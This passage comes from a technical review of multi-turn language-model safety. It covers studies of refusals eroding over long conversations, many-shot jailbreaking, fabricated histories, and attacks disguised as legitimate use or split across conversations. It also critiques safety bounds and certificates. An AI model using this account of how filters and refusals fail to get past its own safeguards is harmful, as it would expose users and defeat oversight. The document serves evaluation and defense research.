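| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Each figure covers only the answers at one depth, so having more chances to fail doesn't by itself explain the decline. The share of conversations that contain an unsafe answer must be at least as high as the unsafe share at any single depth.

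In each of the six rows, 67% to 75% of the total fall occurred by the sixth answer, and the rest occurred over the next 45. Testing five or six exchanges would therefore have detected most of the problem in these models, while testing only the opening request would have missed nearly all of it.

The figures for the first answer are less certain than those for later ones. In the shorter conversations, Salmani and Lewis generated two versions of every message, so each opening request branched into 2,048 paths by depth 11. They repeated this ten times for each model and topic, but each repetition contained only two first answers. A result of 100% therefore means 20 safe answers out of 20, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%. For the longer conversations, they followed 2,500 unbranched paths per model and topic. The uncertainty in the first-answer figures is too small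 to explain falls of 56 to 78 percentage points.

The assistant's answers kept getting worse even as the simulated user's messages became milder. Early in the conversation, the classifier labelled many of the user's messages unsafe. From around depth 30 to 40, it labelled about half or more of them safe for much of the remaining conversation. If only the latest message mattered, milder messages should have led to safer answers. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and partial concessions continued to influence the model through the context.

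They do not treat this as proof, because the classifier measures how harmful a message appears, not how much it pushes the model towards harm. A message such as "Could you expand on the second step?" looks harmless by itself but may be a request for the most dangerous part of the answer. On the Bayesian account, a user calmly continuing after an unsafe answer might also count as evidence that unsafe answers are normal in this conversation.

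The judge could also have affected the results. Salmani and Lewis warn that a classifier reading the whole conversation may be influenced by its increasingly adversarial content. In the *LongGuard* experiments, long harmless text made classifiers miss unsafe passages. In Salmani and Lewis's study, the surrounding text was often harmful, so the classifier could make the opposite error and rate late answers as worse than they were. They mention comparing scores with and without the earlier conversation but don't report the results, and no human checked the labels.

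The experiment uses the same model as both user and assistant, so neither side is more capable than the other. This makes the set-up fairly controlled, but a more capable assistant also faces a more capable adversary, so the experiment can't show which model is safest. The simulated user may also have become milder partly because its own safety training weakened its commitment to the role. A human adversary might stay more consistent, or might give up well before the fifty-first answer.

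The averages also don't show what happened in individual conversations. A safe rate of 22% could mean that 78% of conversations had become permanently unsafe, or that every conversation moved between safe and unsafe answers. The mixture account predicts a pattern closer to the first, because each unsafe answer makes another more likely. Researchers could test this by measuring how often a safe answer follows an unsafe one. Salmani and Lewis recommend measuring recovery after partial compliance, as well as the time to the first unsafe answer.

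The study tested three fairly small open models with two opening requests, so it shows that a large decline can happen but not how common it is. It also can't separate the possible causes, because the length of the conversation, the number of requests, the wording of the latest message and the model's own concessions all changed together.

### Changing the history while keeping the question

Researchers can isolate the effect of the history by changing the earlier conversation and keeping the final request the same. Any consistent difference in compliance must then come from the history. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, with histories that led towards a harmful request.

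Li and colleagues first shuffled the earlier exchanges. Averaged over three random orders, compliance fell substantially. It also fell when they cut each exchange to 30% or 50% of its original length. When they kept only the last one or two exchanges, the model complied less with two than with one, so adding more of a history that had encouraged compliance could make the model safer. They suggest that the second-to-last exchange acted as noise once the opening context was gone.

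A simple sum of evidence doesn't account for the effect of order, but these exchanges formed a connected sequence, in which earlier exchanges can change what evidence a later one provides. The examples in many-shot jailbreaking, by contrast, are separate questions and answers that Anil and colleagues deliberately put in random order. The simple sum may therefore be a reasonable approximation for a list of examples but a poor one for a conversation.

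Li and colleagues also inserted a refusal at the beginning, middle or end of the history. It lowered compliance in every position, most when it came late or replaced the opening exchange. The late-refusal result agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that a single example of refusal works far better at the end of the context. The opening result is harder to interpret, because replacing that exchange both adds a refusal and removes the context that the later exchanges depend on. Deleting the opening without adding a refusal would show how much each change contributes.

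The original histories were built to produce compliance, so almost any disruption, not only shuffling, might make them less effective. A good control would reword the exchanges while preserving their order and meaning. If compliance stayed high after rewording but fell after shuffling, order would clearly matter. The experiment shows that the history has a causal effect, but the size of that effect may be different in histories that arise in ordinary use.

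If earlier refusals make later ones more likely, removing them from the context could weaken the model's protection. Many applications automatically shorten long conversations to save space, so their developers should check whether the shortened version still shows that the model refused.

### What each kind of history can show

The difference between fabricated and accumulated histories becomes clearer when the chance of an unsafe answer is split into two factors. At a given turn, it is

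$$
\Pr(\text{unsafe answer}) = \sum_{H,\,x} \Pr(H, x)\; r(H, x),
$$

where Pr(*H*, *x*) is the probability that the conversation reaches history *H* and request *x*, and *r*(*H*, *x*) is the chance of a harmful answer from there. With a fabricated history, the sender chooses *H* and *x*, so only *r* matters. In an accumulated history, the model's own answers help to determine which histories occur, and a model that consistently refuses will seldom reach the dangerous ones.

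In the worked example, the chance of an unsafe answer is about 50% after two unsafe answers. A sender who can write the assistant's turns can create that history every time. If the model writes its own answers and the user's messages carry no evidence, only 1.3% of conversations begin with two unsafe answers. If better training reduces the starting weight of the ill-behaved component from 5% to 0.5%, that share falls to about a tenth of what it was. But after two fabricated unsafe answers, the chance of another falls only from 50% to 46%. Training that makes the first mistake rarer can therefore greatly improve safety in real conversations but do little against a sender who supplies the mistakes.

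A model's refusals protect it less if a user can easily wear them down. In Salmani and Lewis's experiment, 39% to 62% of answers were unsafe by the sixth answer. The simulated user didn't need access to the assistant's turns, so blocking fabricated answers would not have prevented this.

Each kind of experiment measures a different part of the formula. With fabricated histories, researchers can vary one feature at a time, such as the number of examples, and measure its effect on *r*, but they can't measure how often people and models would produce such histories. Experiments with accumulated histories measure the whole sum for a particular kind of user, including the effect of the model's tendency to refuse, but they don't show which part of the history caused a failure. A high failure rate with a persistent simulated adversary also doesn't establish the rate for ordinary users, whose conversations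 are very different.

Researchers can combine the two kinds of history by recording a real conversation, changing one of the model's answers, and resending the conversation with the same final request. For example, they could replace the model's first concession with a refusal and leave the user's messages unchanged. If the model's new answer to the final request is safe, the concession helped cause the original failure. Repeating this across many conversations would show how much of the decline in safety comes from the model's own answers.

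The method is easiest with models that receive only visible text. When a model's earlier reasoning is also part of its context, replacing an answer but keeping the reasoning behind it could make the history contradictory. On Claude Fable 5.2, the API would reject such an edit if a later reasoning block depended on the changed text, unless the researchers agreed to have the affected blocks removed. They would then need to remove the same blocks from the unedited conversation to tell whether the answer changed because of the edit or because the reasoning was missing.

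## Which assumptions of per-request safety a history breaks

In the per-request formalism, a model is safe to level δ if it answers requests from a distribution *D* harmfully with an average probability of at most δ. Anyone who applies such a bound to long conversations relies on four assumptions:

- *D* is the same in testing and in use.
- Requests are independent of one another.
- A judge can tell whether an answer is harmful from the request and the answer alone.
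- Neither the model nor an attacker influences *D*.

*HiddenGuard* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a way to redact only the harmful parts of an answer, states some of these assumptions openly. Its theory assumes throughout that *D* is fixed and the samples are independent. All four assumptions are reasonable for a test set of single questions, but a history can break each of them.

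### How each assumption fails

When *D* changes between testing and use, the damage to the bound depends on the size of the change. Let *D*′ be the distribution in use. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that *D* and *D*′ give to any set of requests. Because harm scores lie between 0 and 1, the average harm in use is at most

$$
\delta + \mathrm{TV}(D, D') .
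$$

Suppose the tests contain only opening requests, but 20% of real requests come after 50 or more turns. The total variation distance (TV) between test and real requests is then at least 0.2, so a bound of 0.001 on the failure rate in testing gives a bound no better than 0.201 in use. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests can't establish that. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) compares this mismatch to testing a self-driving car on data with little snow, then selling it to someone in a snowy region who drives in snow on nearly every trip. Similarly, someone who keeps one conversation going for weeks makes most of their requests after a long history, which the tests didn't cover.

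The independence of requests matters when developers forecast rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that at least one of *n* requests exceeds some level of risk. If a share *F* of requests stays at or below that level, the chance is 1 − *F*<sup>*n*</sup>. With *F* = 99.99% and 10,000 requests, it is 63%. The formula multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the requests are independent. Requests in a conversation may not be, because people ask follow-up questions and one unsafe answer can make the next more likely.

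The average rate of harmful answers doesn't depend on whether answers are independent, but how those answers are spread across conversations does. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful and the answers are independent, about 40% of 50-answer conversations contain at least one harmful answer. If failures cluster completely, 1% of conversations contain 50 harmful answers and the rest contain none. Clustering also makes tests less informative. If answers within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5, 10,000 answers from 200 conversations estimate the average rate only about as precisely as 390 independent answers would.

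Evaluations commonly assume that a judge needs only the request and the answer. In OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the graders infer the user's intent from the prompt alone. This assumption is harder to defend for agents. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used 144 tasks with simulated tools, most of them legitimate requests that carry some risk. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't say what the new dose should be. The agent should first look it up in the patient's records. A judge who sees only the final change of dose can't tell whether the agent did so, so the judges in this study read the whole record of each task.

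Harm can also be spread across several answers. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) points out that a person can combine individually acceptable answers into dangerous knowledge. Both the individual answers and the whole set would then get a harm score of zero.

The remaining assumption fails even without an attacker, because a model's outputs affect its later inputs. Suppose a developer trains an agent to ask a clarifying question before it acts. Its later contexts will contain the user's answers, which are missing from conversations recorded with the old model. Replaying those conversations tests the new model in situations it might never reach and misses some that it will create. An attacker influences *D* more directly, by choosing what to send.

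### One context in a billion

Suppose *D* gives contexts with hundreds of harmful examples a total probability of one in a billion, and a model always answers harmfully after them. These contexts add only one in a billion to its average harm. If δ is 0.001, they use up a millionth of the allowance, so the model can pass comfortably. But an attacker who can write the history can send such a context every time:

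| Source of the requests | Share with such a history | Harm that these contexts add |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, as in *D* | One in a billion | 0.0000001% |
| Ordinary use, plus one attack per million requests | About one in a million | 0.0001% |
| The attacker alone | All | 100% |

In the middle row, harm is a thousand times the forecast but still far below the 0.1% limit. A developer who monitored only the average could miss an attack that works every time.

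If *r*(*x*) is the chance that the model answers context *x* harmfully, the average bound and a worst-case bound are

$$
\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\,r(x)\,] \le \delta
\qquad \text{and} \qquad
\max_{x}\, r(x) \le \delta .
$$

The average bound only weakly limits the failure rate of an individual context. One context contributes *D*(*x*) × *r*(*x*) to the average, so *r*(*x*) can be at most δ/*D*(*x*). When *D*(*x*) is smaller than δ, this limit is above 1 and has no effect. With δ = 0.001, any one context rarer than one in a thousand could fail every time without violating the bound, and practically every particular long history is rarer than that.

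Random testing is unlikely to find the problem. Srivastava shows that finding a failure of probability ε with confidence 1 − η takes at least ln(1/η)/ε independent tests, which is about 3 billion for a one-in-a-billion failure at 95% confidence. A million tests would almost certainly show no difference between this model and one that is safe after the same histories. The attacker's success rate is 100% on this model and zero on the safe one, so any estimate that is the same for both would be wrong by 50 percentage points on average.

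Testers don't have to wait for these contexts to turn up at random, however. Anil and colleagues wrote the histories themselves and needed only a few hundred requests to show that Claude 2.0 failed. Srivastava also proves limits for testers who choose their own inputs, but the strongest of these applies when a secret cryptographic key hides the dangerous inputs. No such key hides many-shot histories, so anyone who knows about them can test them, but it is harder to test for dangerous histories that nobody has thought of yet.

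Developers could aim for a worst-case bound instead, but this might reduce average performance. Guarantees against the worst disturbance have that effect in control engineering, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes, but researchers understand such trade-offs poorly in language models. Where Wolf and colleagues' assumptions hold, a low bound over prompts of every length is impossible. Developers could more realistically bound the worst case over a stated set of contexts, such as all those with up to 256 examples, though even that set is far too large to check one by one.

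### Letting the request be the whole context

The per-request formalism has a good defense, which is that its formula does not require *x* to be a single question. If *x* is the whole context, the model's distribution of answers and the harm score both already depend on the history. On this view, the fault lies with developers who test short requests, not with the mathematics.

This reply is correct about conditioning, and it preserves much of per-request safety. A judge can see whether an agent checked the patient's records, or whether a user mentioned suicide twenty turns earlier. A theorem that holds for every fixed request also holds for every fixed context, because the model receives the context and the request as one text.

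But *D* must now be a distribution over whole contexts, so it changes whenever the developer changes the model. Suppose 1% of the old model's contexts contain a partial concession, and a new model is more accommodating early on, so 10% of its contexts do. If the new model answers harmfully 30% of the time after a concession and never otherwise, its average harm is 3%, but a developer who tests it on the old model's contexts will measure 0.3%.

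The contexts in one conversation also overlap heavily, so they are far from independent, even if each is a typical draw from the distribution. An attacker can still choose a context that is rare in ordinary use, so the one-in-a-billion example holds.

A few thousand random contexts can give a good estimate of an average over any number of possible contexts, but they can't establish the worst case when there are so many. For example, there are more than 10<sup>750</sup> ways to choose 256 examples from a pool of 1,000 and put them in order. Developers can get closer to the worst case by measuring the average separately at each number of examples and reporting the highest, which would have exposed the many-shot problem. But that figure is still an average over contexts with the same number of examples, and some of those contexts may be worse.

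Finally, even the whole context covers only one conversation. If someone asks related questions in ten separate conversations and combines the answers, no single context contains the evidence.

### A statistical account of jailbreaking

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, also start from prompts drawn independently from a fixed distribution, but their conclusion is about attackers. They split each prompt into a concept, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and a query, such as "Tell me how to". They assume the concept alone determines which answers are possible, while the query affects how likely each answer is.

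Their theorem about pretraining limits how poorly a model can imitate the world's answers. Let *L* be the model's average error on its training prompts plus an allowance for sampling, and let α be the share of prompts with a harmful concept. The average error on harmful prompts is then at most *L*/α. With *L* = 0.01 and α = 5%, this is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the model must imitate harmful material fairly well if its training data contained it. Dividing by α weakens the limit when harmful prompts are rare, for the same reason that an average is uninformative about rare contexts. If α were one in a billion, the limit would be 10 million, which rules nothing out because the error cannot exceed 1.

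The jailbreaking theorem concerns one harmful concept after safety training. An attacker can change the query but not the concept, and each change can shift the model's probabilities only by a limited distance. The attack succeeds if the total probability of harmful answers reaches a threshold. Su and colleagues set the threshold very low, because an attacker can ask many times. They prove that the attacker succeeds with probability at least

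$$
1 - c\,(1 - s) .
$$

Here *s* lies between 0 and 1, and rises with the distance the attacker can cover and with the ratio of harmful to safe answers. *c* measures how densely training concentrates models in the region too safe for the attacker to reach, compared with an even spread over all possibilities. With *s* = 0.99, the guaranteed chance of success is 99% for *c* = 1, 50% for *c* = 50 and zero for *c* = 100. Su and colleagues' claim that jailbreaking is unavoidable therefore depends on *c* being small. If safety training concentrates models strongly enough in that region, the theorem no longer guarantees the attacker any chance of success.

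The probability in this theorem is over the models that training might produce, not over requests. A rare prompt counts as much as a common one, so the result avoids the weakness of an average over *D*. Histories probably strengthen the result, because if the history counts as part of the query, a longer one can shift the model's probabilities further, as in the many-shot experiments, which raises *s*.

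The split into query and concept works less well in a real conversation, where the concept can be in the history rather than the question, as in "Could you expand on the second step?" Su and colleagues list multi-round conversations and the fixed distribution among the limitations of their framework, and leave in-context learning to future work.

Their theorem also doesn't imply that safety must make a model less helpful. When they changed the usual training method to favour safe answers to harmful prompts, the average attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 42% to 37%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a helpfulness test marked out of 10, fell from 6.8 to 6.6.

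### Must safety cost helpfulness?

A safety guarantee limits only harm, so a model that refuses everything satisfies it. A trade-off theorem shows instead that reducing harm necessarily makes the model less helpful. A history could weaken that trade-off by revealing what the user intends, or strengthen it by making an attack look like legitimate use.

Mei and colleagues come closest to stating the trade-off outright. According to their theorem, training a model to minimise average harm over *D* will make its answer to at least one harmless request less useful than before. The proof assumes that safety and usefulness conflict for some harmless request, which is already close to assuming the conclusion. It also assumes that once the model is fully trained, the effects of any small further change on average safety and average usefulness cancel out. Mei and colleagues apply this to the single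 conflicting request, but effects can cancel on average without cancelling for each request, just as +1 and −1 average to zero. The proof therefore fails with or without histories. The conclusion may well still be true, since it needs only one harmless request to get a less useful answer, and allowing histories gives more chances of finding one.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, give a bound that histories affect more clearly. They consider a developer who fine-tunes a model on a task, with a penalty of strength λ for departing from a set of safety examples. Both the task performance and the penalty are averages over fixed distributions. The loss of capability is at most

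$$
\lambda \sum_{x \text{ in both}} D_s(x)\, k(x) ,
$$

where *D*<sub>s</sub>(*x*) is the probability of input *x* in the safety data, and *k*(*x*) measures how much the answers wanted for safety differ from those wanted for the task. Only inputs that occur in both sets of data count.

A locksmith's assistant should answer the question "How do I open this lock without a key?", while the safety data might call for a refusal. For the question alone, with λ = 0.5, *D*<sub>s</sub>(*x*) = 0.1 and *k*(*x*) = 2, the limit on the loss is 0.1. When the history is included, the question follows a work order from the owner in the task data and a remark that the neighbours are away in the safety data. The limit then falls to zero because the two sets no longer share a context.

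So in theory, a history that reveals intent can remove the conflict. The theorem assumes that a model can learn to treat two similar contexts differently, but in practice it may not. The formula also gives only an upper limit on the loss, so a large overlap doesn't prove that safety entails a loss. In the experiments, fine-tuning on computer code caused the smallest loss, apparently because code overlapped little with the safety data. But that data was a general collection of instructions and answers, so the experiments provide little evidence about refusing harmful requests.

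Plaut's results with agents also suggest that gathering more context can ease the conflict between safety and helpfulness. Across training methods, the models' safety and helpfulness scores were strongly negatively correlated (R² = 0.77), and training for both at once only produced another point on the same trend line. Yet the training data contained examples that scored well on both. In many of these, the agent used its tools to collect information and then gave the user clear options instead of acting immediately. The correlation may therefore result from this training method rather than from an unavoidable tradeoff.

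Researchers could test how well chat models use a history to judge intent by adapting *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which contains harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same task. They would keep the final request identical and vary the conversation before it.

### When an attack looks like legitimate use

The locksmith's history helps only if it is genuine. An attacker can write the same work order, which makes the two contexts identical again. As *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) observes, identical text can't reveal different intentions, and how much earlier context would help is still an open question.

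*CAPTURE* (2026) proves a limit of this kind for personal assistants with a long-term memory, which have to tell real changes in a user's preferences from false memories that an attacker has planted. Whatever rule the assistant uses, there is an attack for which

$$
\text{attacks accepted} + \text{genuine changes rejected} \;\ge\; 1 - \mathrm{TV} ,
$$

where both terms on the left are shares, and TV is the smallest distance that an attacker can achieve between what the assistant sees in the two cases. The same reasoning applies to a filter that reads conversations. If TV is 0.3 and the filter lets through only 5% of attacks, it must reject at least 65% of legitimate conversations.

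More history can increase TV because it gives the filter more to compare. But an attacker who copies the histories of legitimate users can bring TV back down to its value for the final request alone. Histories therefore weaken the trade-off only against attackers who don't do this.

Many-shot jailbreaking is harder to disguise as legitimate use, because few legitimate users other than safety researchers send hundreds of examples of harmful compliance. A content moderation company might send hundreds of harmful messages, but with labels rather than helpful replies. A filter can probably block most plain many-shot attacks with little effect on other users, while a false work order is much harder to distinguish from a real one.

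Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that a filter can fail even when attacks differ from innocent prompts. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a source of attacks and a language model such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart. The proof relies on a standard type of cryptographic assumption. The theorem applies unchanged to histories, because a prompt can include a history and the theorem compares two sources of prompts rather than averaging over one. But it concerns a specially constructed model that can uncover hidden instructions that a faster filter has no time to find. The harmful examples in a many-shot attack aren't hidden, and the *LongGuard* classifiers caught every many-shot attack in their test once they checked the text in pieces.

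### Two limits that survive long histories

Glukhov and colleagues consider the worst set of questions an attacker could ask and the worst case over a range of prior beliefs, so their trade-off doesn't depend on how often a question occurs. If an answer raises the attacker's confidence in some dangerous fact from *p*<sub>0</sub> to *p*, the leak is *p* log(*p*/*p*<sub>0</sub>). Going from 10% to 90% confidence, for example, is a leak of about 2. They call a provider safe if the expected leak over *k* answers stays below a chosen limit.

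The provider can do this by giving the real answer only some of the time and a blank otherwise. Suppose a single answer could leak up to 2, and the provider allows a total of 0.1 over ten answers, or 0.01 each. If the leaks simply add up, the model can give the real answer only 0.01/2 = 0.5% of the time. Honest users who ask the same questions lose 99.5% of the benefit. If the limit has to cover 100 answers, they lose 99.95%.

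Other methods may do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit for all methods that meet their condition for each answer. An answer can be very useful only if the honest user wants to know something different from the dangerous fact, or if the answer makes the attacker more confident of something harmless. These methods therefore lose usefulness on questions close to dangerous knowledge, but not on unrelated questions.

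Long histories make this trade-off worse because the same total has to cover more answers. Knowing the context doesn't ease the trade-off, since an attacker can spread the questions over separate conversations. A provider could link the conversations on one account, but that wouldn't stop someone with several accounts.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a limit that holds "for every fixed query", so the query can be a whole context. They ask how much a developer can improve a model's reward score for a given amount of drift from the base model, where drift stands for the possible loss of general abilities. Their account builds on a known formula for the best possible trained model:

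$$
\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} .
$$

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward for answer *y*, not the chance of harm, and β is the strength of the penalty on drift. (Monteiro Paes and colleagues write λ.)

Under the formula, if refusing earns *g* more reward than complying, training lowers the log-odds of compliance by *g*/β in every context. With *g* = 1 and β = 0.1, this divides the odds by about 22,000. But if each example adds 0.5 to the base model's log-odds of compliance, 20 examples cancel the effect of training. Even perfect training with a constant reward gap would shift the curve without making it less steep, much as training in the experiments changed the intercept but not the exponent.

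Keeping compliance low after a long history therefore requires more drift from the base model. If the base model refuses half the time, holding compliance at 1% requires a drift of about 0.64, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a history has cut the base model's refusals to 0.1%, the required drift is about 6.8. Histories strengthen the trade-off in this sense, but drift isn't the same as lost helpfulness. Refusing a harmful request after 256 harmful examples is a large departure from the base model, yet it has almost no effect on honest users.

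The three standard training methods that Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested fell well short of the limit, so developers could improve safety without more drift. They could also make the reward gap grow with the number of harmful examples. That would reduce the slope, but it would require training data that includes long histories and a reward model that detects harm at the end of them.

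## Safety accounts that include the history

A per-request safety score can take the history into account if the request is defined as the whole context, but it still covers only one answer. Several accounts published since 2025 define safety for the whole conversation. This gives trajectory-level guarantees, which limit the chance that a conversation contains any unsafe answer.

### A conversation as a sequence of states

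These accounts represent everything that has happened so far by a state, *s*. At turn *t* the user sends a message *u*, the model gives an answer *r*, and the two change the old state into a new one:

$$
s_t = T(s_{t-1}, u_t, r_t).
$$

One account of safety divides the states of a conversation into safe and unsafe, and counts the conversation as safe only if it never enters an unsafe state. This account drops two assumptions that fail when a conversation has a history, because it allows the user to choose each message in response to what came before and the model's own answers to affect what comes next.

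A conversation can become unsafe even if no single answer looks harmful. *One Turn Too Late* looks for the earliest turn at which one more answer, combined with the earlier ones, would give the user enough to carry out a harmful act. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tracks how far the subject has drifted, what the model has disclosed, and whether its refusals have softened.

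It is hard to decide how much the state should contain. If it is the full text, no information is lost, but almost no two conversations share a state, so researchers can't estimate how often a given state leads to harm. A short summary solves that problem but may give two histories the same state when the model would respond to them differently.

### Multiplying over turns

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, define *k*-turn robustness as the chance that all of the next *k* states are safe, against the most effective attacker:

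$$
\rho_k(s_0) = \min_{\text{attackers}} \Pr(s_1, \ldots, s_k \text{ all safe} \mid s_0).
$$

The conversation starts in a safe state *s*<sub>0</sub>, and the attacker sees the current state before choosing each message.

Let *p* be the lowest chance of staying safe for one more turn, over all safe states and all messages the attacker may send. The chance that *k* turns are all safe is the chance that the first is safe, times the chance that the second is safe given that the first was, and so on. Each of these factors is at least *p*, so

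$$
\rho_k(s_0) \ge p^k .
$$

The turns don't have to be independent, because *p* already allows for the worst safe state that the attacker could reach. But the guarantee shrinks quickly:

| Worst-case safety per turn | 10 turns | 20 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

At 95% per turn, a developer who wants a 90% chance of a fully safe conversation can guarantee only two turns.

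A safety rate measured on first turns can't replace *p*. In most of the tests by Salmani and Lewis, every first answer was safe, so setting *p* to 100% would wrongly imply that those conversations stay safe forever. An average over all turns would also be too high, since an attacker can steer towards the states where the model does worst. To find *p*, a developer has to search for those states, which is much harder than measuring a rate.

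### Safety persistence

Liu and colleagues try to improve on this bound by measuring how close a conversation is to becoming unsafe. The safety margin of a state is its distance from the nearest unsafe state. A system has safety persistence if, from every safe state and against every permitted attacker, the next state is safe and keeps at least a fraction 1 − α of the margin, with probability at least β. Then

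$$
\rho_k \ge \beta^k \ge 1 - k(1-\beta).
$$

If the developer accepts a chance ξ of failure, the last expression implies that a conversation can safely run for an estimated ξ/(1 − β) turns. With ξ = 10% and β = 98%, that is five turns. Liu and colleagues compare this with one turn under the product bound, but they calculate that bound with *p* = 90%. With *p* = 98%, the product bound also allows five turns.

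Persistence can't improve on the product bound under these definitions. Staying safe while keeping most of the margin is a stricter condition than just staying safe, so β can never be higher than *p*. In the tests on Llama 2, β was 0.79 and *p* was 0.78, a difference that must come from how they were estimated. The bound also doesn't depend on α, so it makes no difference how much of the margin survives. A more useful theory would connect the margin to the bound, for example by showing that a conversation with a large margin is less likely to fail on the next turn.

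In a more promising part of the framework, Liu and colleagues group similar conversations into "modes" and measure safety separately for turns that stay within a mode and turns that move to another. In their example of a 20-turn conversation, 17 turns stay within a mode and are each 98% safe, while three change mode and are each 70% safe. This guarantees a 24% chance that the whole conversation is safe. If the attacker could force a change of mode at every turn, the guaranteed chance would fall to 0.08%, so the method helps only if something limits how often the conversation changes mode.

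### Decay without any memory

Liu and colleagues also prove that no tighter bound than the product bound holds for every system. Their example is a system with no memory, which draws a new state at random at each turn. The state is safe with probability *p* regardless of what the user wrote or what happened before, so the chance that *k* turns are all safe is exactly *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

Even if failures on different turns are independent, the share of conversations with no failures falls exponentially with length. A model that fails 5% of the time on every turn, regardless of its history, has only an 8% chance of getting through 50 turns without a failure. A falling share of fully safe conversations is therefore not evidence that histories weaken refusal, unlike the rising failure rate per turn that Salmani and Lewis measured.

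The decay isn't inevitable in every system, however. If a model's failure rate on each turn were 5% divided by the square of the turn number (5% on the first turn, 1.25% on the second, about 0.6% on the third), 92% of conversations would stay safe however long they ran. A bound that uses one worst-case figure for every turn can't show this.

In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, Hu, Robey and Liu (2025) avoid the decay with an idea from control engineering. They look for a smaller set of answers within the safe region, chosen so that no reasonable next message can lead out of the set. An answer about the plots of famous heist films may be harmless in itself but lie outside this set, because a follow-up question could turn it into a plan for a robbery. If every answer stays inside the set, the conversation is safe at any length.

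It is hard to establish that such a set exists. Hu and colleagues train one neural network to predict how the state changes and another to predict whether the next answer will be unsafe, so their certificate applies to the learned approximation of the conversation. The certificate also requires a list of all reasonable messages at each turn. Nobody has such a list, so they train on messages from known attacks and assume these are the worst possible.

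### Tests on six models

Liu and colleagues tested their bounds on 150 harmful requests from AdvBench. Their certified figures combine modes and persistence. The observed figures are the share of 100 conversations that stayed safe while the user moved gradually from an innocent subject to the harmful request:

| Model | 5 turns: certified | 5 turns: observed | 10 turns: certified | 10 turns: observed |
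|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 78% | 32% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 74% | 28% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 65% | 22% | 49% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | 62% | 18% | 45% |
| Llama-2-7B | 36% | 55% | 13% | 38% |
| Vicuna-7B | 28% | 46% | 8% | 30% |

Observed safety was always higher than the certified figure, as it should be if the certificates are valid, but this is a weak test. The attack followed prewritten templates and didn't adapt to the model's answers, so a better attacker might have done more damage. The researchers also estimated worst-case safety from 100 randomly edited prompts per mode, which are unlikely to include the worst edit. All six models date from 2023 or 2024.

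The drop in safety between 5 and 10 turns is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues extended conversations beyond five turns by adding harmless filler before the attack. The longer history may have weakened refusal, but the judge, which relied on refusal phrases and a list of suspicious keywords, also had twice as many answers it could wrongly flag as unsafe.

The certificate's main limitation is the set of attackers it covers. At each turn, the attacker may change a reference message by at most five characters, for instance by misspelling a word. Gradual changes of subject exceed this limit, so the results against them are empirical and carry no guarantee. Raising the limit from three characters to seven lowered the certified five-turn safety of Llama 2 from 49% to 24%. A history of several hundred examples adds tens of thousands of words, far more than any of these limits allows.

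### Adding up the risk instead

A simpler bound avoids the search for a worst case. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, add up the chance of an unsafe answer at each turn:

$$
R = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \Pr(\text{answer } t \text{ is unsafe}).
$$

The chance that a conversation contains at least one unsafe answer can't exceed the sum of the failure rates on each turn. This limit, called the union bound, holds however strongly the turns depend on one another. If the failure rate is 0.1% on each of the first ten turns and 1% on each of the next forty, the sum is 41%. The true chance of a failure would be about 34% if the turns were independent, and could be as low as 1% if all the failures fell in the same 1% of conversations.

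Each probability in the sum is an average over the histories that the model reaches under a given attack, so a developer who retrains the model has to measure the probabilities again. The training loss on single requests can't replace this measurement. Li, Li and colleagues prove that two models can have the same loss even though one never gives an unsafe answer in a conversation and the other gives one at every turn. In their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, five of the seven existing methods they used to train the model on single harmful requests left it more vulnerable to multi-turn attacks, on average, than before.

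They then ask when training on single requests does protect a whole conversation. Their answer is a bound with four main quantities:

$$
R \le \left[\,1 - c\,(1 - e^{2\varepsilon - \Delta})\right] B + L .
$$

*B* is the sum of the original model's probabilities of writing an unsafe token at the points that the new model's conversations reach. The coverage, *c* (ρ in Li, Li and colleagues), is the share of *B* at points that match a training example with the same harmful intent. Δ measures how far training reduced the unsafe probability on those examples, and ε allows for the difference between a training example and the matching point in a real conversation. *L* is any increase in risk at points without a match.

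With *B* = 2, *c* = 0.8, Δ = 3, ε = 0.5 and *L* = 0.1, the chance of any unsafe answer is at most about 72%. If ε rises to 1.5, the benefit of training disappears from the formula and the bound becomes 2.1, which exceeds 1 and so doesn't limit the probability. Even a low bound doesn't prove that the new model is safer than the old one, because *B* measures the old model on the new model's conversations instead of the old model's own.

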